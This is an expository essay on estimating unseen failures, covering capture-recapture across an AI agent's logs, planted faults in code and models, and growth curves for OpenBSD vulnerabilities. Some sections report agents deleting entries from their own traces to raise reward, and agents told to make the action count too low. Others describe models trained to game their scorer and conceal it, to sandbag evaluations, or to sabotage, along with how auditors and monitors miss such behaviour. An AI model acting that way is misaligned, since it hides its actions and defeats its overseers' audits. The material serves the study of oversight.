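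A mail gateway can lose records too, so comparing it with the agent's log may not reveal every missing action.

### Three records and seven counts

Theodoro uses three records, which the paper calls witnesses. The trace comes from the software that runs the agent. The gateway log comes from a program that relays the agent's tool calls to the tools. The end state is the agent's environment after the work is over, plus any messages sent out. The trace and the gateway log lose entries when the software that carries them crashes. The end state survives such a crash, but it does not show actions that the agent later overwrote or undid.

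Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and the three records overlap like this:

| | End state shows it | End state does not |
|---|---|---|
| In both trace and gateway log | 450 | 300 |
| In trace only | 60 | 40 |
| In gateway log only | 30 | 20 |
| In neither | 60 | unknown |

The auditor knows of 960 actions. From only the trace and the gateway log, the two-finder formula gives an estimate of 100 × 50 / 750, or about 7, actions missing from both. That is far too low, because the end state shows 60 actions that neither log recorded. The two logs tend to miss the same actions, perhaps because one crash affects both.

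A log-linear model can allow for this dependence. It represents the logarithm of the expected count in each cell of the table as a sum of terms. Let t, g and e equal 1 if the trace, gateway log and end state respectively contain the action, and 0 if they don't. The full model is

log(expected count) = a + b1·t + b2·g + b3·e + c1·tg + c2·te + c3·ge + d·tge.

The b terms reflect how much each record catches, and the c terms reflect dependence between pairs of records. The last term, d, is the three-way interaction, which lets the dependence between two records change according to whether the third contains the action. For actions that no record contains, every term except a drops out, so the number of these actions, which the auditor wants to know, is the exponential of a.

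The model has eight unknowns, but the table has only seven known counts, so analysts usually set d to zero. This makes the odds ratio between the trace and the gateway log the same whether or not the end state shows the action. Among actions the end state shows, the ratio is 450 × 60 / (60 × 30) = 15. Among the others, the ratio is 300 × x / (40 × 20), where x is the unknown count, which equals 15 when x is 40.

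As with two lists, the data cannot show whether the assumption holds, because the seven known counts would be the same if 100 actions were missing instead of 40. The second odds ratio would then be 37.5.

Choosing the model that best fits the known counts doesn't solve the problem. With three lists, there are eight commonly used models, which differ in the pairwise terms they include. In *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies* (2023), Zhang, Ge and colleagues fitted all eight to simulated data from Jones and colleagues' *Recapture or Precapture?* (2014), where the true total was 200,000. The estimates ranged from 152,553 to 877,366, and the model that scored best on a standard measure of fit gave 306,540. In the simulation, one source passed a fifth of its cases to another, which none of the eight models can represent. A gateway that forwarded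 some of its entries to the trace might cause the same problem.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show with real data how much the choice of assumption can matter. Four lists from the Kosovo war together recorded 4,400 civilian deaths. Setting the highest interaction to zero gave an estimate of 16,941 deaths, while assuming that two particular lists were independent gave 9,691. They preferred the second assumption because they could defend it on the grounds that the two organisations had interviewed refugees in similar places and neither had sought out or avoided the other's witnesses. A lab would need a similar argument based on how its own logs lose records.

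### A test with real losses

In the fifth study, Theodoro tested the method on a system that lost records by itself. Two processes with no shared numbering of actions replayed recorded agent sessions, one through an open-source gateway and the other directly to the server that ran the tools. One small program, a relay, carried the traces from both processes, and a second relay carried both access logs, which served as the gateway log. In the main condition, Theodoro killed both relays simultaneously and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run lasted about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions. On average, 6.8% of these, or about 23, were missing from all three records.

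Theodoro chose the estimator before the runs. It combines the trace and the access log into one list, called telemetry, and applies the two-finder formula to telemetry and the end state. For the table above, this gives 60 × 360 / 540 = 40 missing actions. The trace and access log can depend on each other to any degree, but the end state must miss actions independently of telemetry. An outage removes a whole stretch of actions at once, so Theodoro also widened the interval according to how much the counts varied between sessions.

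The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. Theodoro had decided in advance that the method would pass if the lower end of a confidence interval for this rate was at least 90%, and had predicted that it would fail. The lower end was 94.4%, so the method passed. The median error was 3.9 actions and the median interval was 32 actions wide, so a lab would typically learn that at most a few dozen actions were missing, but not whether the number was 15 or 30.

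The estimate was unreliable without the end state. With only the two telemetry logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the same 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. This comparison is harsh on the logs because the two relays always went down together. Logs that fail at different times might do better.

Theodoro planned 300 runs in this condition but excluded 23 before the analysis because they broke rules fixed in advance. The most common reason, in 17 runs, was a tool call made more than a quarter of a second late. A severe outage could itself cause a run to break the rules, so excluding such runs could remove the hardest cases from the analysis. The study plan therefore required a second figure that counts every excluded run as a failure. That figure is 269 of 300, or 89.7%, with a confidence interval from 85.7% to 92.6%. The interval includes the 90%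 bar, and Theodoro's verdict on this figure is "not shown".

The laptop running the experiment seems more likely than the outages to have caused the exclusions. Most of the excluded runs happened while it was asleep or low on battery, and some runs with no outage also broke the rules during the low-battery stretch. Twenty of the 23 excluded runs left a full record, and the interval contained the true count in 19 of them. Counting the other three as failures gives 288 of 300, or 96%. Theodoro made this check after seeing the results, so it can't replace the planned analysis, but it does make it unlikely that the exclusions hid many failures.

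The overlap between runs is a more serious concern. Each run used 24 sessions from a pool of 72, so many runs shared sessions. Theodoro estimates that this inflates the variance 2.9-fold, which would make the 277 runs worth about 95 independent ones. The method would still pass, with a lower end of 91.5% against the 90% bar. But it would fail if the inflation were above about 4, and the data can't rule out 7.5. The 90% bar is also lenient for an interval that claims 95% coverage, so passing it does not show that the interval is calibrated.

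### Six conditions

Theodoro concludes that the count can be relied on only where six conditions hold:

1. There is no trusted counter that numbers every action. If there is one, the lab should read the counter instead of estimating.
2. The lab can match records of the same action exactly, using an identifier that the AI model cannot alter.
3. At least two logs list every action individually, whatever route the action takes, and no log loses a batch of actions as a unit.
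4. One record is of a different kind from the others, as the end state is from telemetry.
5. The actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest of the actions are.
6. The interval allows for losses that come in blocks.

A lab has to check these conditions by examining how its system is built, because the estimate can look normal even when they do not hold. The first four studies show how wrong the estimate can be in that case. An agent worked through queues of tickets in two simulated workplaces, a back office and an IT infrastructure team. Its logs were complete, and Theodoro then deleted entries from them in thousands of simulations.

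In the first two studies, Theodoro matched records by what each action did, not by an identifier. Two different actions with the same effect could then count as one, which distorted the overlap between the logs. Coverage in the back office was 94.0% in the planned test but 89.3% over 30 new sets of random losses, so the method had passed by luck. Coverage for the infrastructure tickets was 40.1%. Exact matching by identifier raised both to about 95%. Identifiers only help if the entries that carry them are genuine. Coverage dropped to 9.4% when 5% of the entries in all three logs were duplicates, and to zero when 5% were forgeries.

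In the third study, the agent had a tool that runs a script of many operations in a single call. The trace and the gateway log each recorded a script as one entry. Theodoro had expected the agent to use the tool for 5% to 30% of its actions, but the agent used it for 86%. The intervals' coverage fell to 75.9%, even though they were more than eight times as wide as in sessions without the tool. A lab might notice the extra width by comparing the two kinds of session, but it couldn't make that comparison if its agents had always had the tool.

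Listing each operation in a script separately is not enough if a log can still lose all of the script's entries at once. In the fourth study, coverage was 46.9% when a script's entries disappeared together and 95.2% when the same entries disappeared one by one.

Small differences in how often different actions go missing can also ruin the estimate. When Theodoro raised the loss rate by 10% for actions not visible in the end state, coverage fell to 64.7%. With a 20% increase, it fell to 18.7%. The intervals barely widened in either case. With an 80% increase, coverage recovered to 90.7%, but only because the intervals averaged about 1,900 actions wide, compared with 39 at the start. A lab would notice intervals that wide, but it could miss the effect of smaller differences, which makes them more dangerous.

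The live study may have avoided this problem partly because its sessions started at different times. Each outage therefore hit some sessions near the beginning and others near the end. The end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both telemetry logs had lost and 60.4% of the others, so the fifth condition held well on average. Within a session, though, the end state showed only 44% of the actions in the first fifth and 81% of those in the last, presumably because later work overwrote earlier work. According to Theodoro, if the outages had removed only the first fifth of every session, the estimate would have been too low by about a third of an action for each action that telemetry lost. A lab whose agents all start work on the hour could easily have such an outage.

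Losing actions in blocks mainly affects the interval. When 12 consecutive actions disappeared together, the interval's coverage in the back office fell to 55.9%. Widening the interval, as in the live study, restored coverage to 95.2% on a fresh set of random losses, but made the interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide. Widening was not enough when all three records were unreliable in the same sessions, where coverage was 49.5% in the back office and 17.4% for infrastructure.

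All of this evidence comes from one author, and the only test with real losses used one system with one outage per run. Theodoro also designed the tickets so that the end state would hide about two fifths of the actions. The results are a good reason for others to try the method on different systems, but they don't show how it would perform at a lab.

The evidence about agents that hide their actions is weaker still. Theodoro told one group of agents how the counting worked and asked them to make the count too low. The agents found no way around the logs other than the script tool they already had, and Theodoro describes this adversary as weak. The live study had no adversary, and a hostile process there could have forged the identifiers that link the logs. An agent that deliberately kept an action out of the logs would probably also try to remove the action's effects from the end state,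 which would violate the fifth condition and make the estimate too low. Theodoro cites research by Qin and colleagues in which agents deleted entries from their own traces, sometimes without being prompted, when doing so raised their reward.

### When a counter or a stricter rule works better

A sequence counter gives each action the next number. If the surviving entries are numbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, then 3, 6 and 7 are missing. The lab then only has to estimate how many actions came after the last surviving entry. Theodoro compared a counter at the gateway with the three-log estimate under several kinds of simulated loss, using exact matching and the unwidened interval. The table shows the coverage of each. Two of the estimate's figures differ slightly from those above because they come from different sets of random losses.

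| How records go missing | Three-log estimate | Sequence counter |
|---|---|---|
| One by one | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| 20% more loss for actions the end state cannot show | 25.4% | 95.2% |
| In blocks of 12 actions | 57.4% | 0% |
| At one rate shared by all three records in a session | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| 5% of actions bypass the gateway | 92.6% | 0.2% |

When entries disappeared one by one, the counter's interval was also about a third narrower. A lab should therefore prefer a counter if every action passes through it and losses are independent. In the live study, the two processes shared no counter, so Theodoro instead looked for gaps in each session's request numbers. The resulting interval contained the true count in 34 of 277 runs. The three-log estimate was closer to the true count in 223 runs, though it had the advantage of using the end state.

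A lab can also block an action until its record is safely on disk. Shaw tested a system that returns a decision only after saving it. In 70 runs with crashes, network failures and full disks, clients sent about 156,000 requests, and the record contained every decision they received. Saving first slows the system down. On a laptop, it could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer without long delays. Its log can also include decisions that led to no action, since it recorded 287 requests for which the client never received an answer.

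This rule covers only tool calls for which the agent asks permission. An agent that finds another route leaves no entry, just as an action that bypasses the gateway gets no number. The three-log estimate can still count such actions if the other records include some of them.

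## Planted faults in code and in AI models

Planted faults can reveal blind spots that finders share, which capture-recapture cannot detect. Whoever inserted the faults knows how many there are, including any that every finder missed. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method for computer programs in a 1972 technical report. As *Software Quality* describes it, one member of the test team inserts a known number of faults, and the others then find as many faults as they can.

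### Mills's estimate

Suppose the team plants S faults, and the testers find s of them along with n real ones. If the testers catch the same share of the real faults as of the planted ones, then n/N = s/S, and the total number of real faults is

N = n × S / s.

Suppose a lab plants 20 faults, and its testers find 15 of them along with 30 real faults. The estimate is then 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 real faults, which leaves 10 still to be found. This is the same calculation as the two-finder formula, with the planted faults as the first finder's list.

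*Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) states that the estimate assumes the planted faults are representative of the real ones. This assumption is in some ways easier to satisfy than those of capture-recapture, because the testers only have to catch, on average, the same share of planted faults as of real ones. They can share notes or all use the same AI model, and some faults can be much harder to find than others.

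Twenty planted faults give a rough catch rate at best. If testers find 15 of the 20, the 95% interval for the rate is 51% to 91%, so between 3 and 29 real faults could remain. If they find three of four planted faults, the estimate is still 10 remaining faults, but the range is 0 to about 125. Planting 200 and finding 150 narrows the range to between 7 and 14. These ranges account only for chance in how many planted faults testers find. Chance also affects how many real faults they find, which adds a standard error of nearly 4 to the estimated total, however many faults the team plants.

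A difference in difficulty between planted and real faults can do more damage than a small sample. Suppose the real ones are half as easy to find, so that testers who catch 75% of the planted faults catch only 37.5% of the real ones. The 30 real faults found then come from a total of 80, and 50 are left. If real faults are r times as findable as planted ones, the total is n × S / (s × r):

| r | Real faults in all | Left |
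|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 32 | 2 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 53 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 160 | 130 |

The testers' results are the same in every row. Planting more faults of the same kind would not show which row is right, so the team needs other evidence about r.

### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, looked for such evidence in 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written to do the same job. They made 408 versions, each with one planted fault, and measured how long a version ran on average before it failed. A later summary, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, reports that some planted faults were extremely hard to find and others were not, and that the programmers' own faults could be just as hard. The summary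 takes this as support for the view that planted faults and programmers' own faults are about equally hard to find. The support is modest because Mills's estimate depends on average difficulty, which can differ between two sets of faults even when both include very hard ones.

The experiment also showed that faults interact. A planted fault occasionally corrected a real one, so planting can change the number the team wants to estimate.

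Software can also plant faults by making one small change to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most". Programmers call the changed program a mutant. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) use mutants to assess fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program many generated inputs and watch for crashes. They assume that tests which miss the mutants will also miss real bugs. Experiments with 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs partly support this: test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults. This correlation is enough to choose the better of two test suites, but it doesn't show that tests catch mutants and real faults at the same rate, which Mills's estimate requires. In other experiments on older programs, mutants were about as hard to detect as real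 faults, but faults planted by hand were harder, so using them would make the estimate too high.

Automatically planted security bugs seem to err in the other direction. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues built LAVA, a tool that inserts vulnerabilities into programs in bulk, because nobody can measure a fuzzer's miss rate without known bugs. Geng, Li and colleagues (2020) compared 2,669 artificial bugs from three collections, one of them made with LAVA, with 80 real memory-corruption vulnerabilities and found significant differences between the two groups.

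*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) compared how well fuzzers catch synthetic and real bugs. It ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many of the synthetic bugs but none of the 50 known real ones in the same programs. Because the number of real bugs found, n, was zero, Mills's formula would estimate that the programs contained no real bugs, however many synthetic ones the fuzzers found or missed. The fuzzers probably missed the real bugs because those bugs lay in very different places from the synthetic ones, relative to the main path that fuzzers take through a program. Newer injection tools had made synthetic bugs harder to find, but they were still much easier to find than real ones.

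### The AI Cyber Challenge

The American defence research agency DARPA ran a much larger trial, the AI Cyber Challenge, in 2024 and 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. DARPA planted vulnerabilities in the software, but the systems could also find real ones.

DARPA (2024) reported that nearly 40 systems in the semifinal of its AI Cyber Challenge together found 22 of the planted vulnerabilities and one real bug, in the database software SQLite3. Carney's award slides, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give the number planted as 59. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) gives the figures for the final, which had seven systems.

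| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 59 | 63 |
| Planted and found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted and patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real ones found | 1 | 18 |

People who plant faults can miscount them. DARPA first announced 70 planted vulnerabilities in the final and later corrected this to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%.

For the final, Mills's formula gives 18 × 63 / 54 = 21 real vulnerabilities, which would leave only 3 undiscovered in 54 million lines of code. That is hard to believe. *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, by Aggarwal and Singh, reports that in 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity in about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, the testing programme on which DARPA had based the final. Many of the crashes may not be vulnerabilities, and most of the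 projects were not in the final, but more than one crash for every two projects suggests that software of this sort still had many undiscovered vulnerabilities.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the organisers' data. Their account helps explain why the 86% does not apply to real vulnerabilities. The organisers made most of the planted vulnerabilities by hand, modelling them on past ones. They put 30 of the 63 into recent changes to the code and gave the systems those changes to examine, a hint that would not be available for a vulnerability that had been in a program for ten years. In three of the C projects, they mostly chose vulnerabilities that were easy to find, because they wanted to test how well the systems could repair them.

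Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted vulnerabilities. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. If such a fuzzer had also found six real vulnerabilities in each language, the pooled catch rate of 34 out of 63 would give an estimated total of 22. Separate rates for each language would give 8 in C and 34.5 in Java, a total of 42.5, which is nearly twice as many. The estimate therefore depends on the mix of planted faults. A lab that wants an overall catch rate has to plant each kind in the proportion in which it really occurs, which the lab does not know. Separate rates avoid this problem, but they need enough planted faults of every kind, and four finds in Java are too few for a reliable rate.

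The final also gave a modern example of interacting faults. In one PDF library, a planted flaw that made the program hang kept interrupting the search, so the systems could not reach other flaws behind it. Faults were also hard to count. The organisers planted five memory errors in one function of another program, but they all followed the same pattern, and some systems fixed them all with a single patch. Under the rule that one fix means one failure, those five would count as one. DARPA had counted 18 real vulnerabilities, but Zhang and colleagues count 25.

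### Hidden flaws trained into AI models

Researchers who study misbehaviour in AI models plant flaws for the same reason. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that naturally occurring misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is hard to evaluate because the truth about it is often unknown. The researchers therefore trained known flaws into models, which they call model organisms.

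In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave it to four teams who did not know what the flaw was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four attempts to find one flaw cannot give a catch rate for flaws in general. Later in 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, a catch rate of 70% with a 95% interval of 35% to 93%.

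Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

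The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second AI model wrote varied pieces of text for the target model to continue. The method of planting mattered about as much. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods, which used documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which used conversations. Success varied even more between behaviours. Using ordinary conversation, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 17 of 64.

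Suppose a lab's auditors find two hidden behaviours in a new model. With a catch rate of 58%, Mills's formula gives a total of 3.4, so one or two are left. With a catch rate of 22%, it gives 9, so seven are left. The hundreds of runs make each average precise, but they do not show which planted model most resembles the new one. For this reason, Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many kinds of target.

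Real audits are harder in another way. In the agent's test, every model was known to have a hidden behaviour, and wrong guesses carried no penalty as long as one of the ten was right. A lab's auditors do not know whether there is anything to find, so they can also raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at UK AISI that included this risk. Sandbagging means that a model hides what it can do during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not, and gave the other three odd behaviours as a distraction. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It classified only one correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that did not sandbag. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly. If a lab counted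 false alarms like these as real finds in Mills's formula, n would be several times too high.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic that went better. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor, working from an AI agent's reports and transcripts, identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the clear evidence in individual ones. The saboteurs did not try to hide, and because there were only three, an auditor who catches 37% of saboteurs would still catch them all about one time in twenty.

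Researchers disagree on whether flaws that arise naturally would be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted flaws may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model. Taylor and colleagues see reasons on both sides. A natural sandbagger might be easier to catch, because a model trained directly to sandbag can do so without written reasoning that would give it away. But a natural sandbagger could also adapt to the auditors' methods. They add that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate any detection rate.

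More basically, researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. No score on planted flaws of familiar kinds would have revealed that the tests missed these. OpenAI then used the failures to write new tests. A lab can plant flaws of these kinds from then on, but it still can't plant kinds it hasn't thought of.

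### Planting tests in live operation

Airport security officers look at X-ray images of bags all day, and almost none of the bags contain a weapon. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many countries require it, both to improve detection and to identify officers who miss too many threats. The planted threats are harmless, and they test officers during normal work, whereas in a separate exam officers would be expecting threats.

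However, when Riz à Porta and colleagues asked officers to rate a representative sample of the planted images, 24% showed visible artefacts. If officers caught every planted image with an artefact and 70% of the others, their measured catch rate would be 77%. The airport would then think they miss 23% of threats when they really miss 30%.

Realism is even harder to achieve when testing an AI model, which may behave better if it recognises a test. Anthropic showed an AI judge transcripts from its automated audits and transcripts of real coding work, and asked it to pick the more realistic. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the audit 50% of the time. This judge picked it 4.6% of the time, rising to 32.8% when the audits used real system prompts, tools and code.

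A lab could safely plant test requests that its safeguards ought to stop by sending them from accounts it controls, because any answers would reach only its own staff. Suppose a lab sends 200 test requests in a month and its monitors catch 160 of them, along with 40 genuine attempts by users. Mills's formula gives an estimate of 50 genuine attempts, 10 of which the monitors missed. This estimate counts incidents in real use, and the 10 missed attempts could have exploited anywhere from one flaw to ten. The estimate is probably too low, since real attackers keep trying until something works, and staff who write test requests may not.

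Switching off a filter is riskier, so the lab should do it only on a separate channel that carries artificial traffic, and then time how long staff take to notice. The channel has to use the same alarms as the real service, or the test is not useful. On such a channel, Anthropic could have tried the setting that left its filter missing and learned within days that no alarm would go off. Estimating the catch rate precisely takes many such tests. If a lab runs twelve in a year and staff notice nine within a week, the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from 43% to 95%.

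To plant missing log lines, the lab can delete known entries from the copy that reviewers see and keep the original log. The deletions should match the ways the lab's own systems lose records, including the block losses that made some of Theodoro's intervals unreliable.

For all of this, the lab must keep an exact list of what it has planted and hide it from the finders. Cameron warns that planted faults may stay in a program after testing. Similarly, if the lab forgets about a test, a real filter could stay off. Staff who know about the tests might also dismiss a real alarm as a planted one, so they should treat every alarm as real until someone has checked the list.

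A lab can't safely plant an exploitable fault in a model it is serving to the public, but it can plant one in a private copy. For example, it can undo the fixes for earlier failures and give the copy to testers who have never seen those failures. These failures are real rather than invented, but they are probably easier to find than the rest, since someone has already found them, and that would make the estimate of undetected failures too low.

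## Growth curves fitted to security holes in OpenBSD

A lab with no second team and no planted faults still knows when it found each failure. If it fixes failures as it finds them and no new ones arrive, it should find them less and less often. A reliability growth model uses this slowdown to estimate how many failures are left. Engineers have fitted such models to ordinary software faults since the 1970s, and in the 2000s a few researchers tried them on security holes. They produced one of their most carefully dated records for OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first.

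### Finite and infinite curves

The Jelinski-Moranda model of 1972 assumes that a program starts with N faults, that all of them are equally likely to show up, and that programmers remove each one perfectly when it does. If each fault shows up at rate r, the rate of new failures after i fixes is r × (N − i), so every fix lowers the rate by r.

The Goel-Okumoto model of 1979 describes the same slowdown as a function of time. The expected number of failures found by time t is

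a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the expected total and b is the rate at which testing finds each one. With a = 100 and b = 0.1 a week, a team starts by finding about 10 failures a week. After ten weeks it has found 100 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 63, which leaves 37, and new ones arrive at 3.7 a week.

Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model of 1984 allows for some faults being easier to find than others. The easy ones tend to go first, so later fixes achieve less, and each fix lowers the rate by a constant percentage. The expected number found is

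K × ln(1 + ct),

which rises more and more slowly but never levels off. The model therefore has no finite total. With K = 61.5 and c = 0.18 a week, it produces almost the same curve as the first example for ten weeks:

| Weeks of testing | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 52 | 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 18 | 33 | 45 | 55 | 63 | 86 | 99 | 100 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 19 | 33 | 45 | 55 | 63 | 94 | 144 | 183 |

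During those ten weeks the curves never differ by more than one failure, while a count of 63 would typically vary by about 8 through chance alone. A lab with ten weeks of data therefore could not tell whether it had 37 failures left or an unlimited number.

Real data produce the same ambiguity. *Applying Software Security Growth Model to Web Browser Software* fitted three finite models to vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. Two fitted almost equally well, but one implied about 1,170 vulnerabilities in total and the other about 2,740. The third, which fitted slightly worse, implied 225.

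### Dating the holes

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years from the release of version 2.3 in May 1998. They counted 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in version 2.3. They fitted the growth models only to these 87, which they called foundational, so new code could not add to the population while they measured how fast it shrank.

To find out which vulnerabilities were foundational, they merged OpenBSD's own list with four public databases, then read old versions of the source code to see when each flaw first appeared. When in doubt, they chose the earliest possible date. They dated the discovery by the public report or the first attempted repair, whichever came first. Such dating is hard to automate. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later traced the lines changed by each patch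 back to the releases that introduced them. The earliest and latest candidate releases were the same for only 38% of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities.

Ozment and Schechter counted closely related vulnerabilities found within a few days of each other as one find, because growth models assume that finds are independent. Someone who discovers a new kind of mistake will often look for the same mistake elsewhere and report several vulnerabilities in a week. Ozment's earlier study of version 2.2, *Software Security Growth Modeling* (2005), tested seven models with and without this grouping. Three passed their tests on the 68 grouped finds, and none passed on the 79 individual ones. There is a good reason for the grouping, but Ozment conceded that filtering data is always suspect.

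### Which model passed, and what it estimated

Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. But it was slow. Finding half of the known foundational vulnerabilities took 2.6 years from the release of version 2.3. The true median time to discovery must be at least that long, since any vulnerabilities that nobody had yet found would raise it.

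Ozment and Schechter then fitted seven growth models. They required each model to fit the past data and to predict when the next vulnerability would be found. Before each find, a fitted model gives a probability distribution for the waiting time. The tester records the probability that the model gave to a wait shorter than the actual one. If the model is right, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many finds. If they bunch near 0, vulnerabilities are turning up faster than the model predicts.

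Of the seven models, only the logarithmic one passed. Its estimated rate fell from one vulnerability found every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end. The software also produced a "purification level" of 67.6%, which Ozment and Schechter interpreted as the share of foundational vulnerabilities already found. That would mean about 129 in total, with 42 still unfound.

This figure is hard to interpret because it is a share of a total, and the logarithmic model has no finite total. Continued from its final rate, the curve predicts 42 more finds in about six years and about 65 in ten, and it keeps rising after that. The test of predictions cannot establish the number of holes because it checks only the wait for the next find. A model can predict that wait well and still be badly wrong about how many holes there are.

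A model that assumes a finite number of holes would not have given a reliable estimate either. If discoveries follow the Goel-Okumoto curve, with x in the first half of a study and y in the second, the total is x² / (x − y). For 58 and 28 this gives 112, which leaves 25 undiscovered. Moving four discoveries from one half to the other, which could easily happen by chance, changes the number undiscovered to 14 or 46. Ozment and Schechter also found that exponential models like this one did not fit their data.

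A year later, in the dissertation *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, Ozment (2007) analyzed a slightly longer version of the record, with 97 foundational finds. The logarithmic model no longer passed, but two models that had previously failed now passed. They predicted 52 and 68 more finds over the next ten years. Ozment's tests also showed that finds of some types of vulnerability were not independent, even after grouping. Ozment calls the earlier use of growth models on these data "theoretically unsound".

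Shi and colleagues extended the record to 2020 and collected 114 vulnerabilities found after the first study. These include flaws in newer code, so they don't directly test the forecasts for foundational flaws. The number of known vulnerabilities per line of code mostly fell from release to release, though this may be partly because people had less time to find flaws in later releases. New code was not reliably safer than old code.

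Researchers had some success in forecasting how many vulnerabilities would become known in other products, but this is little evidence of how many remain. Ozment compares forecasts that Alhazmi and Malaiya made for seven operating systems and web servers. Their best curve had average errors of 15% to 30%. A straight line, which implies that vulnerabilities are not running out, did better for two of the seven, with an error of 5% for Windows 2000.

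### Searching harder or less hard

Growth models need time to be measured in search effort, such as hours of testing. Vulnerability databases record only calendar dates, and nobody knows how many people were looking at OpenBSD in any month or how good they were. Suppose a lab has so many failures that its testers always find 10 per full week of work, and it gradually moves them to other projects, so that their hours fall by about 10% a week. After ten weeks they will have found about 63 failures, and the running total by calendar week will exactly follow the Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 100. The estimate of remaining failures will then be 37, even if there are thousands.

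If people search harder, they can hide a real decline in the number of vulnerabilities left to find. Ozment's 2005 study covered four and a half years in which interest in computer security grew rapidly. The best model estimated that people had found 58.4% of the vulnerabilities in OpenBSD 2.2, but a separate test could not rule out that people were still finding vulnerabilities at a constant rate. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, had reached a similar result for other software. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found more direct evidence that effort matters. The number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software and in the web server Tomcat rose and fell with the number of people making them.

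In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a new kind of bug finder on OpenBSD, Anthropic's AI model. About a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total, found a 27-year-old bug and several dozen other problems. Finds had declined for two decades, and nobody could have predicted this result from the curve.

The project's patch lists suggest that the pace of fixing has risen since then. The list for release 7.7 had 11 patches by late October 2025, about six months after the release (OpenBSD, 2025). The list for release 7.9 had reached number 43 at about the same age (OpenBSD, 2026). Some of these patches fix crashes or other faults unrelated to security, and the lists don't give the cause of the increase. More searching is a likely cause, since *From Report to Patch, the OpenBSD Errata Process*, a talk by one of the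 system's developers (Bluhm, 2026), discusses how a growing number of AI reports affects the work.

The number of vulnerabilities in these lists also depends heavily on the counting rule. A single patch in September 2026 covered 35 separately numbered vulnerabilities in one outside program, which Ozment and Schechter would have counted as one. According to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9*, OpenBSD's developers classed the repair of the 27-year-old bug as a reliability fix, so that bug might not count at all. The narrowest rule counts only remote holes in the default installation, and OpenBSD claims only two of those in thirty years.

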